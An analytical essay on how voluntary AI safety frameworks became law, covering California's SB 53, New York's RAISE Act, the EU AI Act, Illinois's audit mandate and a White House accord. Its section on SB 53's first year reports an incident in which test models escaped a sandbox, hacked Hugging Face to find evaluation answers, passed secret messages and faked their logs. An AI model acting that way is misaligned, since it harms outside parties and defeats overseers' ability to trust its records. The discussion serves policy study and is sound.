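PCI DSS developed differently, because the card brands wrote the rules and give a certificate little weight after a breach. Edelman's account therefore seems to apply where the people judging compliance did not write the requirement and cannot easily test it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might work. The Therac-25 test form suggests that paperwork helps when a reviewer has the skill and time to read it.

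Researchers already see the process in AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of how companies turn AI governance into products, concludes that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes how different groups negotiate the meaning of the EU AI Act's abstract requirements.

### Incumbents and the rules they already meet

A more suspicious explanation is that established companies shape requirements to match what they already do, so compliance costs them little and their smaller rivals a lot. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, cite the economist George Stigler's argument that industry may capture its regulators, and later work suggesting that compliance costs can strengthen the largest firms.

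Their own model shows how a visible requirement can leave harm in place even without capture. A company sells an AI system to a customer. It chooses how open to inspection the system will be and how much to spend on preventing harm, and it pays a penalty only if somebody finds evidence. The customer decides how closely to monitor the system, and monitors less if switching suppliers would be expensive, because the evidence would give it little leverage. The company provides only the minimum openness that buyers demand. In a worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the company does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the company reduces this only to 37%. Cheaper switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. The percentages depend on the chosen inputs and don't measure any real market, but a small shop that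 buys a scan certificate and checks nothing else follows a similar pattern.

In the four histories, the customized approach fits the incumbents' account best. Companies asked for it, and few small shops could use it. The PCI Security Standards Council also prepared its 2026 guidance on it with its Board of Advisors and a roundtable of executives from assessor firms, groups in which small shops have less of a voice. But nothing here shows that any company wanted the approach in order to burden a rival, and companies that use it take on more work.

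Elsewhere, established firms more often tried to keep requirements soft, as they did with the 2012 cybersecurity bill and the compliance language in the NIST framework. These firms seem to have influenced whether a requirement hardened at least as much as its content.

### Four survivors

All four frameworks are still in use and well known, so their histories are easy to find. A study of these four cannot estimate how often voluntary standards harden, because it would look the same even if nine out of ten from the 1990s had faded without ever acquiring a consequence. The only failed certificate in the record is c:cure, which is included because it developed alongside one that succeeded.

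The table also has fewer than sixteen independent cases, because ten of its rows come from two bodies, the FDA and the card industry's Council, and each body made its decisions in similar circumstances. Most entries in the last column are reasons the publishers gave or events that came shortly before a change, and neither proves a cause. With so few independent cases, several of the five explanations were bound to fit some of them by chance.

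### Conditions to look for in a new field

The more of these conditions a requirement in a new field meets, the more likely it is to harden. The power to refuse comes first because no requirement in the table became binding without it.

1. Somebody can refuse a sale, a licence or a contract over the missing artifact, and has shown a willingness to do so.
2. Different assessors can check the artifact in the same way at different companies, without relying on the company's own account.
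3. Several leading companies already produce it, preferably in a common format.
4. Enough similar cases will come up, before the technology changes, to repay the cost of writing a rule.
5. The requirement has a date, and whoever could postpone it has little reason to.
6. Withdrawing the requirement would take more than a memorandum.

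## 2023 to 2026: AI safety frameworks go from voluntary pledges to law

Leading AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the nonprofit evaluator METR first proposed such plans under the name Responsible Scaling Policies. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted one, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and promised stronger safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

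### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, but the commitments didn't yet require a safety framework.

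In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each agreed to publish an AI safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

| | Company policies, from September 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
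|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards | No framework | A framework with thresholds |
| Publish | The policy | Reports on each significant new model | The framework, with exceptions for sensitive content |
| Report | Whatever the company chose | Information on risks, to governments and other companies | No fixed reports |
| Keep | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
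| Deadline | None | None | February 2025 |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Seoul commitments made the artifact more specific and gave it a date, but nobody could refuse a company anything for missing it.

### California and New York

California's first AI safety bill was stricter than the law it later passed. Senate Bill 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, then proposed an approach based on "trust but verify". A second bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), became law in September 2025. An early version included third-party audits, as the San Francisco Public Press reported, but the final one did not.

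The law's preamble gives the existence of company frameworks as a reason for acting. Legislators found that publishing a framework was already an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, has the full text. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

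1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards once a model reaches them
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
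8. responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff follow the framework
10. managing risks from the company's internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful supervision, or a model escaping control.

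With each new model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The system card, which companies already published at release, can serve as this report. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

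The law contains few rules on record-keeping. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the original text for five years. Companies do not have to keep raw test results, but one that discarded them would struggle to show that it had followed its framework.

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the two laws require as identical. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

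New York kept some stricter provisions. The final RAISE Act, signed on 27 March 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which wrote the state's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and pay a share of the office's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office could use its rulemaking power to require more specific evidence without new legislation.

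| | EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A safety and security framework, and a report on each model | A framework on ten subjects | The same |
| Publish | Summaries, where needed to limit risks | The framework, and a transparency report with each model | The same |
| Report | The framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries on internal use | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; a disclosure statement |
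| Keep | Documentation, for ten years | Original text of redacted passages, for five years | The same |
| Starts | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not filing the statement |
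| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |

### What the laws leave to the company

SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, in the words of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It sets no particular standards for what they disclose. The state requires a framework and can penalise a company for breaking it, but the company decides what counts as dangerous.

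OpenAI's framework, published on 28 May 2026, illustrates the room this leaves. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks. At tier 2, a model might automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. At tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI uses tests to help decide whether a model has reached a tier, but describes the decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It has not yet settled on tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference.

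An assessor could confirm that OpenAI ran its tests and wrote down its reasons, but two assessors using only the framework might well disagree about whether a particular model belonged in tier 2.

The arrangement resembles an ISO 27001 audit, in which a company can do worse by missing its own strict deadline than by meeting a lax one. If one developer promises that outsiders will test every model before its own staff use it, another promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate", and both skip the tests, the first has broken its framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second probably has not broken its own. Developers can also revise their promises without anyone's approval, though SB 53 requires them to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

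In February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI appeared to be calling the framework's criteria ambiguous instead of admitting a breach. The allegation remains unproven, but ambiguity is a convenient defence for OpenAI because it wrote the criteria itself.

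Companies can also choose which of their promises become legally binding. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further. OpenAI likewise kept its Preparedness Framework alongside its new compliance framework. The penalty for breaking a framework applies only to the document written for the law, but SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also covers the voluntary policies.

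Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it stops companies from quietly abandoning practices they had adopted voluntarily. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is not enough.

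The law makes it harder for companies to drop their safety promises, but it also gives them a reason to word those promises vaguely. Outsiders can correct for this only if they can see what a company did as well as what it published.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives European officials more power to investigate. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show compliance, while companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. The FDA's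 guidance for device makers works similarly.

Unlike SB 53, the Code commits its signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. SB 53 holds a developer to such a commitment only if the developer wrote one into its own framework.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It has three main powers, listed by Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, and can impose fines as well:

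1. **Documents (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that the provider had to write, and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code.
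3. **Correction (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** A provider that breaks its duties, or refuses any of these requests, can face a fine.

No American state law gives officials the second power. Without it, officials who read only documents depend on the company's account of its tests.

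Martino Lena argues that access will not be enough, since the Office must still enforce definitions that companies wrote. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test doesn't show whether the model could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger but avoids missing it. A company that counted them as failures could report a much safer-looking model from the same answers.

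To expose such choices, Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points in a model's development where companies must make a judgement. Companies would state what they decided at each point and why, but would remain free to decide. The card industry similarly requires more evidence without dictating the decision when a company sets its own interval for reviewing logs, because the company must then write a targeted risk analysis.

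The Act is meant to eventually rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The Code of Practice fills the gap for general-purpose models until such a standard exists.

The gap has caused more trouble for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft of the new standards to go out for public comment, on quality management, did so in October 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, which left companies facing requirements without the standards to explain them.

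In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final start date of December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal did not postpone the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. The card industry had published detailed requirements first and then given companies three years to meet them, which is easier to plan for than a deadline that depends on someone else finishing a document.

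### NIST's AI framework and ISO 42001

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It covers AI in general, not frontier models specifically, and its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it is voluntary and has no certificate. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. A year later, after a change of administration, the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

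Texas has used the generative AI profile much as Ohio used the Cybersecurity Framework. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of certain harmful uses of AI can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed the profile.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, works like ISO 27001 and requires much the same documents, with an AI policy instead of a security policy. Its Statement of Applicability covers an annex of 38 controls. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the company records how an AI system could affect individuals and society. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for some of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025.

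The certificate shows that an auditor examined how a company manages AI. The auditor does not test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a certified developer could still set its danger thresholds too high.

SB 53 ties frameworks to these standards only loosely. The first of its ten subjects requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating standards, but the law doesn't specify any. OpenAI writes that ISO 42001 and the NIST framework "informed" its approach, which doesn't commit it to any particular requirement in either. Its wording on information security is firmer: it describes its programme as aligned with ISO 27001 and backed by outside evaluations.

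### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not file them with the state, so there is no official list. The state's first summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, though staff who work on these risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the investigation under way at the time concerned sexualised images made by xAI's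 chatbot.

The first serious test came in July. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of two models with their usual safeguards reduced. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

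At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took it apart:

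- The model must use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. In July the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.
- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. This was arguably the case, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

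Later evidence strengthened the first point. According to Mission Local, METR's independent report in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The third point still depends on a judgement about future risk that a company must make before the state has seen any evidence. The legislators' briefing described only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception.

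Even for a reportable incident, California's law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena recommend reporting unexpected events before harm occurs, and giving agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's does, so both have the same gap.

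Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack. Officials learned about the hack from company disclosures and from researchers to whom OpenAI had chosen to give access. Those researchers agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Company thresholds did have some effect that summer. In August OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes a framework working as intended. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company also asked the state to expand the safeguards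 in SB 53. OpenAI's leaders had opposed the stricter bill two years earlier.

The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published on 10 November. It starts from the dilemma that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this by producing evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. They also want stronger outside evaluation, enough reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the prospect of AI fully automating AI research.

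Judged by its own purpose, the law did poorly in its first year because its reporting rules did not capture the most informative incident. The field is also small. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to file them. Lauren Edelman's research on employment law found that regulated organisations can end up defining what the rules they follow mean, and people moving between these organisations is one way that could happen here.

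A week later, the state proposed to reduce some of the discretion it had given companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order a shutdown in an emergency. A year earlier, California had left outside audits and a shutdown requirement out of SB 53.

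## 2026: independent audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois requires the outside audits that California left out of SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois became the third state with a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, 2026, *IL SB0315*), with sponsors from both parties.

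### Who has to hire an auditor, and when

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer doesn't have to be based in Illinois. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate such a model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs.

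Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. A year later, from 1 January 2028, they must write, follow and publish a safety framework that covers the same ten subjects as California's. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Most of the affected companies will already have published frameworks for California, so the audit is the main new burden.

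Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

### What the auditor must conclude

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so a developer that owns shares in an evaluation company cannot hire that company as its auditor. Payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

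The Act does not require auditors to be licensed or accredited. It does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop a developer from switching to a more lenient one. It is also unclear on whether an auditor may sell a developer advice on the framework that the auditor will later audit. American law bars the auditors of listed companies from selling those companies many kinds of consulting, and under PCI DSS an assessor who helped to design a customized control may not test it.

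The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act refers to "materials" and does not mention running tests on the model itself, which the EU's AI Office can demand.

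The report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
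- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Suppose a developer's framework promises that before releasing any model, staff will test whether it can help make a biological weapon. If the model scores above 80% on the test, they will add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The Act does not prescribe the auditor's steps, but they would probably look something like this:

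1. The auditor reads the unredacted framework and lists each promise that somebody could check.
2. For each model released that year, the auditor asks for the test results, the date of the test and the name of whoever approved the release.
3. One model scored 83% on 3 March and went on sale on 10 March. The auditor looks for proof that the filter was running by then.
4. Another model went on sale on 2 June, but its test is dated 9 June. The developer broke its promise, and the auditor must decide whether the deviation was material.
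5. If it was, the report describes it, gives the developer's explanation and recommends a remedy, such as a release checklist that staff cannot skip.

The Illinois audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. The auditor therefore has no reason to question the developer's 80% threshold. Even if most biologists thought that a model scoring 50% was already dangerous, the developer would still have complied. A rival that set its threshold at 95% could release a more dangerous model without a filter and receive a clean report. The auditor's recommendations also cover only how the developer can comply better, not whether it should promise more.

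Auditors have even less to check when a promise is vague, such as OpenAI's promise to make "a holistic judgment". The Act also doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could disagree about the late test in June.

The audit can cover the substance of a company's claims in one way, because Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its filter blocked nearly all dangerous questions, but its own records showed that half got through, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have grounds to report it.

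The audit also excludes the duty to report incidents, because it covers only section 10 and that duty is in section 15. An auditor could check whether the developer followed its framework's procedure for responding to incidents, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the developer should have reported an incident to the state. The Act lets a developer comply through equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules require an independent audit that, unlike the Act's own, covers incident reporting.

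Even with these limits, the audit could change which records companies keep. In Illinois, unlike California, a developer will need records that satisfy an outside auditor every year, although the Act doesn't list them.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

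Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. However, it gives the state no clear way to do so. The Act is still stricter about disclosure than the card industry, where a Report on Compliance normally stays confidential.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or publishes a false statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty for failing to file the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The state cannot keep a model off the market because of a bad audit,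 whereas the FDA can refuse to clear a device.

A published report would probably matter more than the fine. If it found a material deviation, the attorney general could use the finding as evidence that the company broke its framework, and customers could use it to decide whether to trust the company. This also gives the developer a reason to choose an auditor who rarely finds material deviations.

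### The White House accord

The federal government asked for audits without passing a law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

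The accord has four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes as layers:

1. **Controls.** The company puts "robust internal controls" on its frontier models.
2. **Internal monitoring.** Its own staff monitor the models' safety.
3. **An external audit.** An independent auditor assesses whether the controls work.
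4. **Board oversight.** A committee of the board evaluates the reports of the internal and external auditors.

The structure closely resembles the one listed companies use for their accounts, in which management runs the controls, internal and external auditors check them, and the board's audit committee receives the results. The third commitment also goes further than Illinois by having auditors assess whether controls work. They might test whether the filter in the earlier example stops dangerous answers, while an Illinois auditor need only confirm that the developer installed it as promised. But each company still designs its own controls, and the accord lets the company and its auditor decide what "working" means.

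Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The reporters also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The accord had no dates until early December. The administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, then met the six companies, and the White House published the deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

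| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

Companies therefore have four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor, and their own minimum standards are due a month after that. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The only thing due by the end of December that involves an outsider is, in effect, a signed contract. The accord does not define a qualified auditor, so a company could hire an accounting firm, a security consultancy or a research nonprofit.

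Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the summer's hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Think tanks were similarly divided. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

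The older frameworks support the Atlantic Council on this point, because their requirements became binding only once somebody could refuse a company something. So far the White House can only embarrass a company that misses a deadline. False claims carry more risk, because a company that announced an audit it had not commissioned might violate state bans on misleading safety statements.

### Evaluators already inside the companies

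Two of the six companies had given outside evaluators access before the December deadlines. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that first proposed safety frameworks, access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside large banks. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside models.

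| | Illinois audit, from 2028 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law | The company's agreement | The company's agreements |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Who publishes | The developer, within 30 days | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, independently |
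| What the company can hold back | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with reasons | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are not yet the company's general practice.

The comparison with bank examiners fits the daily work, but examiners have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw, while METR's access depends on Anthropic continuing to allow it. Embedded staff may also come to see a company's problems as its employees do. Working closely with the company makes them more useful but also increases this risk.

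A restricted scope can limit an evaluator as much as redactions do. The researchers who investigated the July hack of Hugging Face, for example, had agreed not to examine how OpenAI's safeguards performed. Readers of a published assessment therefore need to know what the company excluded from the inquiry as well as what it redacted.

An embedded evaluator can still question whether a developer's framework is adequate, which the auditors required by the Illinois Act won't have to do. For example, a METR researcher who thought a danger threshold was too high could say so in a report, provided the agreement with the company covered the subject. For now, the outsiders best placed to make that judgment have access at the companies' invitation.

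### Accreditation, access and the pace of change

People who favour outside checks disagree about what makes one trustworthy. Assurance firms, which sell audits and similar checks, want auditors to be accredited and to apply set criteria. The argument for this is sound, though limited. An auditor who reports that a company "complied" needs criteria to judge its conduct against, and customers can rely on the report only if another competent auditor would probably have reached the same conclusion. Accreditation would also make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm with no relevant skills.

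Large accounting firms would gain from an accreditation system for AI auditors, because they already have the licences, procedures and staff that such schemes tend to reward. They have also started to advise on AI oversight. For example, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, November 2026) describes how boards could oversee AI more actively. Smith, Link and colleagues work for EY, one of the world's largest auditors. The firms' interest in accreditation is a reason to look at what it has achieved elsewhere, though it does not make their advice wrong.

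Earlier schemes for approving auditors have a mixed record. Vendors approved by the card industry to scan online shops certified a test shop that researchers had filled with serious faults. Britain's c:cure scheme, which assessed auditors individually, had qualified only eleven after 19 months. A strict scheme for frontier AI could face the same shortage of auditors. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can currently do this work.

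Evaluators consider technical access more important. Suppose a developer's report gives a model a score of 40% on a hacking test. An accredited auditor reading that report could confirm the figure and the date. An evaluator with access to the model could find out whether the testers had let it use a web browser and write its own programs, then run the test again with both. If the score rose to 75%, the original figure would have been accurate but badly misleading, and someone who had only read the documents could not have known.

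An evaluator with access to the model still needs a criterion for deciding whether 75% is too high, and accreditation would not make weak evidence stronger. The Illinois Act requires professional auditing standards and some technical expertise, but it does not require accreditation or grant an explicit right to test the model. The audit mainly checks whether a company did what it promised, which suits accounting firms better than laboratories.

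Other critics doubt that any method can keep pace with the technology. An annual report may describe models that the developer has already replaced. Records may also be less reliable than in other industries, because the system being audited could have altered them, as the agents in the July hack did when they faked parts of their own logs. That seems a strong reason to give auditors independent ways of testing a model, and to be modest about what a clean report proves. It is a weaker reason to do without audits, because the developer's own staff rely on the same logs.

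### Auditors before criteria

The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. No comparable rules exist for auditing the safety of frontier models, and the Act names no standard. ISO 42001 comes closest among standards with an established audit, but its auditors do not test models.

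The older frameworks mostly developed in the opposite order, with requirements coming before certification. BSI published testable requirements two months before c:cure certification opened. The requirements for defence contractors date from 2015 and the steps for checking them from 2018, years before the government planned to make outside certification the norm.

The first version of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, gave assessors no testing steps, but it did contain exact rules, such as a minimum password length. An assessor might have wondered how many accounts to sample, but not what the password rule meant. An auditor of a frontier AI developer in 2027 may have to decide both what to sample and what the rules mean.

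The Illinois Act gives the field almost 18 months from the governor's signature to develop audit criteria, but it does not assign anyone to write them. Under the White House accord, companies must hire auditors before their own internal standards are due, which leaves no time to develop criteria. An early audit requirement may still be useful, because it gives auditors with clients a reason to write methods and developers expecting an audit a reason to keep records.

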